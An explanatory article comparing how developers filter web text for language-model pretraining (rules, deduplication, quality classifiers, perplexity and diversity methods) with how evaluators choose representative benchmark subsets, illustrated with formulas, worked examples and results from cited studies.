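# Choosing Training Data and Choosing Test Data: Why Filtering for Cleanliness and Filtering for Representativeness Have Different Goals

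## What is being selected, and what is each selection for?

In work on language models, data selection means choosing a smaller set of examples from a larger one. Developers collect text from the web, discard most of it, and train a model on the rest. Evaluators start with a collection of test questions that is too expensive to run in full and look for a few hundred that can represent the whole collection. The two tasks share many methods, but whether one recipe for picking good data would work for both depends on what "good" means in each case.

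The first and largest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Most of this text comes from web pages. A large crawl runs to trillions of tokens, and a good deal of it is spam, menus and garbled text, so developers filter it by choosing which documents (individual pieces of text, such as web pages) to keep. Some use simple rules about length or repetition, and others use a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text that someone has labelled good. Even the modest pool used in *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024), a study of how to choose pretraining text, held some 220 billion tokens. It was the English part of one standard web scrape, cut into about 217 million slices of 1,024 tokens.

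An evaluator's pool is far smaller, and most of the compute goes into running models on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and an item is one question or task together with its answer key or grading rule. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, has about a thousand test items; MMLU, which covers academic subjects, has about 15,000. Developers now run many such benchmarks on each model. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that running one small open model through OpenCompass, a platform with more than 60 test tasks, takes about 1,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites 4,200 GPU hours for a much larger model on HELM, another multi-task suite. Testing may also be repeated during training. *Efficient Benchmarking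 Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) points out that a researcher would ideally test every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) on dozens of benchmarks. Evaluators are therefore interested in test subsets, small parts of a benchmark that they run in place of the whole. Papers often call such a subset a coreset.

### What the developer wants

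Engstrom and colleagues wrote the developer's aim down as an optimisation problem. Let S be a set of k examples from the pool, and let A be the whole training procedure, so that A(S) is the model that comes out when a developer trains on S. Fix a target distribution, meaning the kind of text or task on which the model ought to do well. The best choice is then

$$S^{*} = \arg\min_{S \subset \text{pool},\; |S| = k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}\big[\, \ell(x;\, A(S)) \,\big]$$

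Here ℓ(x; A(S)) is the trained model's loss on example x, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right continuation. E is the average over target examples and over the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The chosen set is the one, among all sets of that size, whose trained model has the lowest expected loss on the target.

Nobody can solve this directly. To be sure how good a given S is, you would have to train a model on it and measure the loss, and there are about 23 quadrillion ways to pick just two slices out of 217 million. Engstrom and colleagues instead use a statistical estimate of how each example shifts the final loss, while most developers use filters.

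The formula has no term for grammar, tidiness or truth. Whether a page is near-nonsense or a polished essay, it belongs in S only if training on it lowers the loss on the target. Cleanliness is a proxy, based on the hypothesis that clean text trains better models, and that hypothesis needs evidence. In *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) define an example as high quality for a training run if spending budget on it improves the target objective from the model's current state. The same page may thus be valuable to one run and useless to another. Their objective is also the loss on a target distribution, but they cap the total number of tokens instead of the number of examples and let the choice change during training. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses Engstrom and colleagues' formula unchanged.

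The developer has to choose the target tasks. For a general-purpose model, Engstrom and colleagues recommend tasks that resemble those it will be used for.

### What the evaluator wants

An evaluator has no model to improve. The models exist already, and the question is how well each of them does on the full benchmark D, which the evaluator hopes to learn from a subset C. Bowyer and colleagues split the work into two stages. The evaluator picks C, a set of n items, and then fits a function f that takes a model's results on C and predicts its average score on D. Both stages draw on source models, which evaluators have already run on every item. New models are those that they run only on C. Zhang and colleagues measure success by the estimation gap, the average distance between predicted and true scores over the new models, so that the task becomes

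$$\min_{C \subset D,\; |C| = n,\; f} \;\; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big|\, \bar{s}(m, D) - f(\mathbf{s}(m, C)) \,\big|$$

where m runs over the M new models, s̄(m, D) is the true average score of model m on the full benchmark, and **s**(m, C) is the list of its results on the subset. The simplest f just averages that list. A fitted f can do more: if the source models all score some ten points lower on C than on D, it will learn to add the ten points back.

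In the developer's formula, the value of a training set depends on the one model trained on it, while in this formula the value of a test subset depends on many models, none of which changes in the process. Well-written, important or hard items make C better only to the extent that those properties help recover the scores. High scores on C do not make it a better subset.

The whole set also has a different standing in the two problems. For the evaluator D is the standard, so that taking C = D gives an error of zero and no subset can do better. For the developer the whole pool is only one more candidate, and a well-chosen part of it may train a better model for the same amount of computing. That is why a developer may throw away most of a corpus and be pleased with the result, whereas an evaluator who throws away most of a benchmark can at best hope to have lost nothing. (Whether D is a good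 standard in its own right is another matter, since benchmarks contain faulty items.)

Good comparisons between models are often more useful than exact scores, as Bowyer and colleagues remark. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which covers suites of datasets for time-series classification and recommender systems, treats choosing a subset as a problem of preserving the models' ranking. A second version of the testing objective is therefore to choose C so that the models rank in the same order on C as on D.

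### The score matrix and three measures of agreement

Evaluators keep the source models' results in a score matrix with one row per model and one column per item. The invented example below has five models and eight items, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an evaluator chooses items 2, 4, 5 and 7 as the test subset and uses the plain average on them as the prediction.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Full score | Score on items 2, 4, 5, 7 |
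|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 87.5% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 75% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 25% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |

Root mean squared error, or RMSE, measures how far the predicted scores lie from the true ones. For each model one takes the difference between the two, squares it, averages the squares over all the models, and takes the square root:

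$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (\hat{y}_m - y_m)^2}$$

with y for the true score and ŷ for the predicted one. The subset misses by 12.5 points on four of the models and by 25 points on model B, which gives an RMSE of about 15.8 points. The plain average of the misses is 15; squaring gives the large miss more weight.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Both run from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for perfect agreement. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. In the example, the subset puts model C above model B, so two models move by one place each and rho is 0.9. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that are in the same order on both lists, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, of which nine agree and one does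 not, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which here is 0.1. Even a high tau can leave many pairs swapped. Among 100 models there are 4,950 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 means that about 250 of them are swapped. Tau also treats a swap at the top of the list the same as one at the bottom, although a swap at the top matters much more to anyone who wants to know the best model.

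A subset can preserve the order of the models even when its scores are far from those on the full benchmark. If every model scored 20 points lower on the subset, the RMSE would be 20 and tau would be 1. Conversely, two models half a point apart may change places even when the RMSE is very small. Every model gets item 1 in the table right, so an evaluator who wants only the order can drop it without changing the order, but a prediction of the full score has to allow for it.

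An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If a mixed subset overstates a model's coding score by ten points and understates its mathematics score by ten, the overall score is right but both parts are wrong. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the error for each of five capabilities, including coding, mathematics and tool use, as well as for the total. Its score matrix covers 18 models and 61,498 items from 35 benchmarks, or about 1.1 million cells. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues could not obtain about 4% of the scores, partly because some models had become unavailable, so they estimated them.

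Filling such a matrix takes a lot of compute, but an evaluator can then test candidate subsets on the source models without running them again. One method that Zhang and colleagues tested draws 10,000 random subsets and keeps the one that predicts best. The same search over training data would require training 10,000 models. But the number of source models limits how much the evaluator can learn from the matrix. Bowyer and colleagues treat the items as features, the inputs of a prediction, and the models as the data points from which to learn it, so an evaluator with 30 source models has only 30 data points, even if the benchmark holds thousands of items.

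### Where researchers have drawn the contrast

The distinction between choosing training data and choosing test data predates the current benchmarks. Active learning, which picks the training examples most worth labelling, was already a large field when Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) asked in *Active Testing* which test examples are most worth labelling. They worked mainly on image classifiers, in a setting where each label costs money, and argued that choosing test examples requires different principles because the tester is not fitting a model to the data. Their main worry was selection bias, the systematic error in an average when some examples were more likely to be chosen than others and nobody corrects for it. They judged it "far more harmful for testing than it is for training".

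Zhang and colleagues caution that selecting training data and selecting test data for language models have significantly different objectives, even though both can use the same method. K-medoids, a clustering method popular for choosing test subsets, is also a classical technique for choosing training subsets. But the goal of training, they write, is to reduce error and improve the model, while the goal of evaluation is to get an unbiased estimate of a model's performance so that comparisons are fair.

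Wang and colleagues write that pretraining filters typically put "data cleanliness and safety" ahead of representativeness. A set is representative when it has the same make-up as some stated larger set, here the full benchmark. They make this remark while surveying earlier work and give no experiment to support it there. It is narrower than the claim of Zhang and colleagues because it concerns what filters happen to favour, which a developer could change by filtering differently. The difference in objectives would remain even for a developer who cared nothing about cleanliness, because a set that trains the best model still need not be one that recovers other models' scores.

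Yao and colleagues put less weight on the difference. They hold that choosing a benchmark subset can largely be viewed as an application of coreset selection, which researchers have often studied for training data, and that many of its methods apply directly. They may well be right about the methods. Their own procedure looks for a set in which every item of the full suite has a similar item nearby, an idea with a long history in training. But they measure success differently than one would for training data. They judge the subset by how closely it reproduces the scores of held-out models, and they train no language model on it.

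Because the aims differ, mistakes in selection also have different consequences. A developer who filters training data badly gets a weaker model, which a sound test will reveal. But a badly chosen test subset makes the test itself unreliable. It still produces a score for each model, and only a run on the full benchmark would reveal that the scores are off. The error affects every decision based on those scores, including the developer's choice of filter.

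This also applies to decisions about safety. If a developer holds back any model that scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous skills, but uses a short version of the test that underrates strong models, it may release a model that the full test would have stopped. This is plausible because Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods of predicting full scores from small subsets on 19 benchmarks, and most did worse than a plain average over a random sample once the new models were more accurate than the source models.

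## How is text chosen for training?

Commercial developers rarely publish their filters, so the clearest description of a current pipeline comes from an open one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built the training data for a family of open models and reports how much text each step removed. About three quarters of the pretraining tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. The team used 104 snapshots from 2013 to the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents.

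A snapshot stores pages as HTML, so a program has to extract the readable text. Common Crawl also offers ready-made text files, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that these keep too much menu text and boilerplate. The Olmo team ran an extraction program called Resiliparse on the raw pages, following Li, Fang and colleagues (2024). In *DataComp-LM*, they had chosen Resiliparse because it ran eight times as fast as its main rival, and models trained about equally well on text from either program.

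The table follows the crawl through the filters that came next.

| Step | What it removes | Share removed | Documents left, as a share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Sites on a blocklist of spam and adult sites | 0.9% of the crawl | 99.1% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40.4% of the crawl | 58.7% |
| Symbols | Documents with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% of the crawl | 36.6% |
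| Repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 12.5% of the crawl | 24.0% |
| Line clean-up | Stock phrases such as "read more", and documents with little else | 2.8% of the crawl | 21.3% |
| Language | Documents not in English | 2.4% of the crawl | 18.8% |
| Sentences | Documents with few sentences or many malformed ones | 3.7% of the crawl | 15.2% |
| Exact copies | All but one copy of each text | 67% of remaining documents | 5.1% |
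| Near copies | All but the newest version | 23% of remaining documents | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | Passages that recur across documents | 14% of remaining text | 3.8% |
| Quality and topic | The lowest-scoring 40% in each topic, and more through sampling | 67% of remaining documents | 1.2% |

The first four rules together remove 76% of the crawl. A page that breaks several rules counts only toward the first one applied, so each rule's share would change if the order did. About one document in 80 reached the final training mix. Running the first seven steps and scoring every surviving document for quality cost about $11,300 in rented computing.

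### Rules about the surface of a page

Most of these rules are older than Olmo 3. Xu and colleagues note that open corpora mostly combine two earlier sets of rules, one from C4, which Google made from a 2019 crawl, and one from the corpus DeepMind used to train its model Gopher in 2021. Each rule computes a simple statistic and compares it with a threshold. Gopher's rules keep a document if it has between 50 and 100,000 words, if its average word is three to ten characters long, and if no more than 30% of its lines are duplicates. They also check for stop words such as "the" and "of", which almost all English prose contains but lists of keywords mostly lack. C4's blunter rules drop every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, and every page that contains a curly bracket, the phrase "lorem ipsum" or any word from a list of bad words.

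Penedo and colleagues drew on more than fifty such filters when they built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Of C4's rules, the punctuation rule raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the most, but it removed around 30% of tokens. FineWeb therefore uses a milder version, which keeps a document if more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation.

Under these rules, a page is good if its statistics resemble those of ordinary prose, so a fluent page of false medical advice passes all of them. The rules ignore subject matter, but they remove a larger share of pages on some subjects than on others. The curly-bracket rule removes pages that show program code, and the 50-word minimum removes short forum answers along with empty pages. The procedure doesn't include a comparison of the kept pages with the original set, so nobody has to check how much of each kind remains.

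The language filter uses a learned score instead of a hand-written rule about the text. FineWeb and Olmo 3 both use fastText, a small, fast text classifier, and keep documents that score at least 0.65 for English. Filtering rules tuned on English can work poorly in other languages because word and sentence lengths differ. FineWeb2, a later multilingual corpus, sets thresholds for each language from that language's statistics.

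### Removing copies

Deduplication, the removal of exact or near copies, cut the Olmo 3 web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A program can easily find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each text, and it then keeps one document per fingerprint. The standard method for finding near copies, such as the same article under two different page headers, is MinHash, which tolerates small differences.

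MinHash first breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity J of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so MinHash relies on a shortcut. A hash function gives each run a pseudo-random number, and the program records only the smallest number in each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is exactly J. Penedo and colleagues repeat this with 112 hash functions, sort the results into 14 buckets of eight, and treat two documents as copies if all eight numbers agree in any bucket. The probability of that is

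$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - J^{8})^{14}$$

which comes to about 5% for documents that share half their runs, 77% for those that share three quarters, and more than 99.9% at nine tenths. The program then joins matching documents into clusters and keeps one from each. Ettinger and colleagues use 26 buckets of 11, which aims at a similarity of 80%, and then compute the true overlap within each cluster to weed out false matches. Their third pass cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur in different documents.

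Deduplication can also make a corpus worse. Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all snapshots, working backwards from the newest, so an old snapshot kept only pages that no later one contained. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. They then trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, after deduplicating the removed text. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists, perhaps because good pages stay online for years and so appear in many snapshots. FineWeb therefore removes copies only within each snapshot. Ettinger and colleagues accept that frequent copying is a weak sign of quality, but they still remove copies across the whole pool and later repeat the documents that their quality classifier scores highest.

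MinHash misses pages that cover the same content in different words. SemDeDup (2023) uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It groups the documents into clusters, compares pairs only within a cluster, and drops one of any pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applies the same method to video and reports using 10,000 clusters and removing about 30% of the clips. *CuraWeb* (2026) removes duplicates from web text by comparing words first and embeddings second. Some of its clusters held hundreds of thousands of documents, up to 99.96% of them redundant. It replaces the usual fixed threshold, such as a similarity of 0.95, with a weighted vote on documents near the boundary, because a hard cut-off discards useful technical pages.

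All these methods select documents that differ from the others in the pool. They keep one copy of each spam page. By design, they also change the proportions of the corpus, so a licence text that appears on a million sites ends up with the same weight as a page that appears once.

### Classifiers that learn from good examples

Developers use quality classifiers to separate clear explanations from muddled ones, which rules and deduplication cannot do. These classifiers are small models trained on labelled text to score pages.

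Li and colleagues started from a pool of 240 trillion tokens and trained a fastText classifier to find documents that resemble chosen reference text. The positive examples were OpenHermes 2.5, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Ordinary web pages were the negative examples. The classifier learns a vector for each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages the vectors over a document, and turns the average into a probability that the document belongs with the positive examples. This simple model did better than the other classifiers they tried, and human judgements of quality were of limited use for finding good training data. Their final corpus, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier in the same way for Olmo 3 and added chat transcripts to the positive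 examples.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate web pages for their educational value, and then trained a much smaller classifier to predict the rating on a scale from 0 to 5. Keeping only pages that score at least 3 leaves 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Lowering the threshold to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). What a developer counts as good text therefore depends partly on how much text the training run needs.

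According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the FineWeb-Edu classifier favours educational material, while the DCLM classifier favours more varied, conversational writing. The SmolLM2 team settled on a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. The classifiers' scores also depend on style. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which documents were rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, which was meant to change their wording but not their content. The rewriting reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

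When there are many scores, someone has to decide how to weigh them. Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-rater*, did this by experiment. They computed 25 scores for every document, from word counts to ratings of reasoning and cleanliness, and combined them into a weighted sum:

$$Q(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{25} w_j\, Q_j(x)$$

They drew a set of random weights, selected the documents with the highest Q, trained a tiny model of 18 million parameters on them, and measured its loss on validation text. After repeating this with 256 sets of weights, they fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the weights, and used it to search for the weights with the lowest predicted loss. Educational value got the largest weight, 5.64%, and reasoning got 4.44%. Cleanliness, which covered formatting and stray advertisements, got only 1.17%, and writing style 0.05%. The pool had already been cleaned and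 deduplicated, which may explain part of this, but the result fits poorly with the idea that tidiness matters most in training text. Rating the corpus took about 1.4 times as much computing as training the main 1.3-billion-parameter model, although other projects can reuse the ratings.

Some classifiers remove harmful text regardless of its quality. Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, used a small classifier for toxic language. Ettinger and colleagues rely on the blocklist for web pages and list no such classifier, but they do screen their academic PDFs for personal data. One model checks the first page for sensitive details, and a second identifies the document type, since a person's name and employer are appropriate in a research paper but not in a leaked bank statement. This step removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

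Developers use nearly all quality classifiers for top-k selection, in which they score each document on its own and keep the k highest-scoring ones. If the pool holds a thousand good tutorials on photosynthesis, all of them score well and are kept, while local sports reports may all score badly and be dropped. A document's score doesn't depend on what else the developer has kept, so a sports report scores no higher when it is the only one left.

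### Scores from a model's own errors

Another family of methods needs no examples of good text, because it measures how a model responds to each document. The best-known measure is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. For a text z of |z| tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|z|} \sum_{t=1}^{|z|} \log P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Some early corpora included only text with low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, which in effect defined good text as text like Wikipedia.

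In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) took 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed through rule-based filters, cut it into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and ranked these by perplexity under a separate reference model. They then trained new models on the bottom, middle or top of the ranking and tested them on held-out text from the same crawl. The middle worked best. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle 50% improved test perplexity by 0.97% over training on the full set, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. The lowest-perplexity text was never the best choice, presumably because much of it is repetitive, while the highest-perplexity text probably includes a lot of noise. Zhuang and colleagues later also found that models trained on the lowest-perplexity text did worse than models trained on a random sample, by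 2.25 points averaged over eight benchmarks.

Gradient-norm scoring comes from image classification. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, score an example by how hard it pushes on the model during training. The gradient g is the vector that shows how the loss on one example changes with each of the model's weights, and the GraNd score of an example x with label y at training step t is the expected length of that vector:

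$$\text{GraNd}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{w_t} \left\| g_t(x, y) \right\|_2$$

The score is the expected length of an example's gradient over random starting weights and training orders, which Paul and colleagues estimate by averaging ten runs. They prove that leaving an example out of one training step changes the loss on any other example by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. An example with a low score can therefore have little effect, but one with a high score may also have little effect, because large gradients can cancel one another out. They also propose EL2N, a substitute that takes less computation. It is the length of the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If a model gives the right class 0.7 and two wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1, the score is the length of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), or about 0.37.

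Using EL2N scores from early in training, Paul and colleagues dropped half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, without losing accuracy. They also reported good results for GraNd scores computed before any training, but Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not reproduce these results and traced them to a software bug. Paul and colleagues then corrected their paper. On text, Marion and colleagues found that selecting data by EL2N never beat training on the full dataset.

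Here an example counts as good if the model still has something to learn from it. Mislabelled examples also count, because their errors stay large. Paul and colleagues got better results when they left out a small number of the highest-scoring examples. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept only a small part of the data, and they suggested that choosing the examples with the highest errors can drop an entire subpopulation that is present in the test data. Like the quality classifiers, this method ignores the make-up of the data it selects.

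Neither perplexity nor gradient norms became a standard step in building large corpora. Xu and colleagues report that developers of large open corpora still usually rely on rules and separate scoring models because these need less computation, although newer research methods do use gradients, mostly their direction and not just their length. Perplexity is also still used in faster forms, such as a 2026 method that replaces the model with simple token frequencies and cuts filtering time by a factor of more than 1,000. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the documents with the top and bottom 2% of perplexities and had it explain what made them so hard or easy. They used the answers to derive 14 quality criteria for a rating model.

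### Fixing the proportions by hand

Since the scores don't measure the make-up of the corpus, some developers control it separately by ranking documents only against others of the same kind. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) extends the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to more than 100 languages and keeps the best 10% of documents within each language, which preserves each language's share of the pool. Zhuang and colleagues hold the shares of their source collections fixed, and Peng and colleagues sample documents to match the distribution of sources and subject areas.

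Ettinger and colleagues sorted the Olmo 3 web pool into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers of quality. They discarded the bottom eight tiers of every topic and repeated the best tier up to seven times. Because they made the cut within topics, even a topic whose pages all score badly stays in the pool. They also changed each topic's share of the data. Starting from the web's own proportions, they trained many small models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of topics, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark results from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best prediction. It gives much more weight to science, mathematics and software than the web does.

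Such controls also work only for the categories the developer chose in advance. The top tiers of health text, for example, might hold mostly textbook-style explanations and hardly any patients' accounts, and health's share of the mix would not show this.

### Selecting for diversity

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, break with top-k scoring of separate documents and choose the set as a whole. Their measure of diversity, G-Vendi, starts from the gradients that the documents produce in a small language model. Where GraNd uses the length of a gradient, G-Vendi discards the length and keeps only the direction. Let K be the table of similarities between the directions of every pair of documents, and let λᵢ be its eigenvalues, scaled so that they add up to 1. Then

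$$\text{G-Vendi}(K) = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is roughly the number of different directions in which the set pushes the model. A set of n documents scores 1 if their gradients are identical and n if their gradients are all at right angles to each other. A document's contribution depends on the others in the set, so a second, nearly identical tutorial adds almost nothing.

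Since nobody can compare every possible set, Spokes gives every document a weight and adjusts all the weights together, by repeated small steps, to maximise

$$\alpha \ln Q(w) + (1 - \alpha) \ln \text{G-Vendi}(K_w)$$

where Q is the weighted average quality score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier and α sets the balance between quality and diversity. At the end it keeps the documents with the largest weights. To make this affordable, Lee and colleagues compute gradients for only the last two layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and compress them from about 200 million numbers to 1,024. In a test on 200,000 documents, the compressed version chose 95.5% of the same documents as a version with 17,920 numbers.

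A random sample of 500,000 documents from the DCLM pool had a G-Vendi score of 315. Spokes raised the score by 489 points, while SemDeDup raised it by only 7. Lee and colleagues then trained one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens chosen in different ways and averaged their accuracy over ten benchmarks.

| Selection method | From DCLM | From FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.5 | 45.1 |
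| SemDeDup | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| Top half by quality score | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Spokes, diversity only | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Spokes, diversity and quality | 54.0 | 46.5 |

The combination came first on both corpora, even though its documents had a lower average quality score than those chosen by quality alone (2.95 against 3.18). The paper reports one score per method and no spread over repeated runs, so the margins should be treated with some caution. Much of the lead over quality filtering on FineWeb comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The quality-filtered model scored 49.5 on it and the combined one 63.7. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ from their own suite because models tend to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. Without BoolQ, the lead falls from 1.9 points to about 0.6 on FineWeb, but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on DCLM.

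A diverse set is still not representative. A random sample has the same mix of text as the pool, apart from chance variation. Spokes raises the diversity score by departing from that mix, giving common kinds of text less than their natural share and rare kinds more. That may suit a developer, who wants the model to learn something new from each document, but anyone who treated the selected set as a sample of the web would get a distorted picture of it.

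## Does cleaner text train a better model?

Cleaner text usually trains a better model when the amount of training is fixed. Li and colleagues designed DataComp-LM to test this by holding the model, the training recipe and the number of tokens fixed and changing only the text. They score each model by its average accuracy on 22 tasks, rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. A model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 28.8 billion tokens, scored 27.5 when the text had passed only rule-based filters and deduplication. Keeping only the text with the lowest perplexity raised the score to 29.0, and keeping only the pages that their fastText classifier rated highest instead raised it to 30.2.

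Some sensible-looking filters made the model worse. When Li and colleagues kept the pages that other pages were most likely to link to, the score fell to 26.1. In larger runs, with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, the score depended heavily on the examples used to define good text. A classifier trained to select pages like synthetic instructions and Reddit explanations gave 41.0. The same classifier trained to select pages like Wikipedia gave 35.7, which is below the 36.9 of RefinedWeb, a public corpus that uses no quality classifier. Replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and question-and-answer pages helped when the web text was loosely filtered, but it lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web text came from the study's best filter. Wikipedia and books are generally considered clean, so cleanliness alone can't explain why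 that filter worked.

Stricter filtering also helped. Keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from the strictest selection, and it scored 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 66.2%.

Penedo and colleagues found similar gains for FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. They trained one model of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and another on the same amount from FineWeb-Edu. Accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, while the next best public corpus needed about 300 billion to reach that level. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers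 for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports gains in other languages, using one-billion-parameter models trained on 103 billion tokens each. Selecting data with a classifier trained on many languages raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 42.4% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 38.6% in Spanish, compared with a random sample of the same corpus.

One recent result is less favourable. *CuraWeb* reports that models trained on text filtered by rules alone did about as well as models trained on text from the full pipeline. The model-based filter's contribution was to keep about twice as much text as the rules did.

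Discarding a mediocre page does no harm if a better one can take its place, and in most of these experiments the developer had more text than the model could use. For the 138-billion-token runs, Li and colleagues started from a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens, so even a strict filter left enough text to train on.

### When the text runs short

Developers of the largest models can't count on such a surplus. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Li and colleagues use as their standard budget, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion tokens, but DCLM-Baseline holds 3.8 trillion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a collection that began with 245 billion raw pages, and it treats every filter as a trade-off between quality and volume. The developers rate a filter by dividing the rise in average quality per token by the share of tokens it removes, and they apply no quality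 classifier to mathematics pages.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked what happens when the pool of text stays fixed and the compute grows. They define the worth of a dataset D as the best loss that any model can reach by training on it, whatever the cost:

$$\mathcal{L}^{*}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\; \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big)$$

Here M is the number of parameters, N the number of training steps, 𝒜 the training procedure and ℓ the loss on held-out text. This resembles the developer's objective that Engstrom and colleagues wrote down, except that model size and training length can vary.

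Training on all 240 trillion tokens in the pool behind DataComp-LM was far beyond the researchers' budget, so they made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample. The table gives the size of each version and how many passes through it a 10-billion-token training run would take.

| Version of the sample | Share of tokens kept | Tokens | Passes in a 10-billion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
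| Unfiltered | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million | 711 |

They trained models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for many different numbers of steps, and added 7-billion-parameter models in later tests. Their main measure was the average loss on three corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic Cosmopedia. All three are clean, so any bias from the choice of test text would favour the filters.

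With little compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst of the six. For the 15-million-parameter model, it never caught up with the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens of training. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it did better than all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models needed less training to reach that point. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. Because the DCLM-Baseline version had only 14 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of it, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The unfiltered sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

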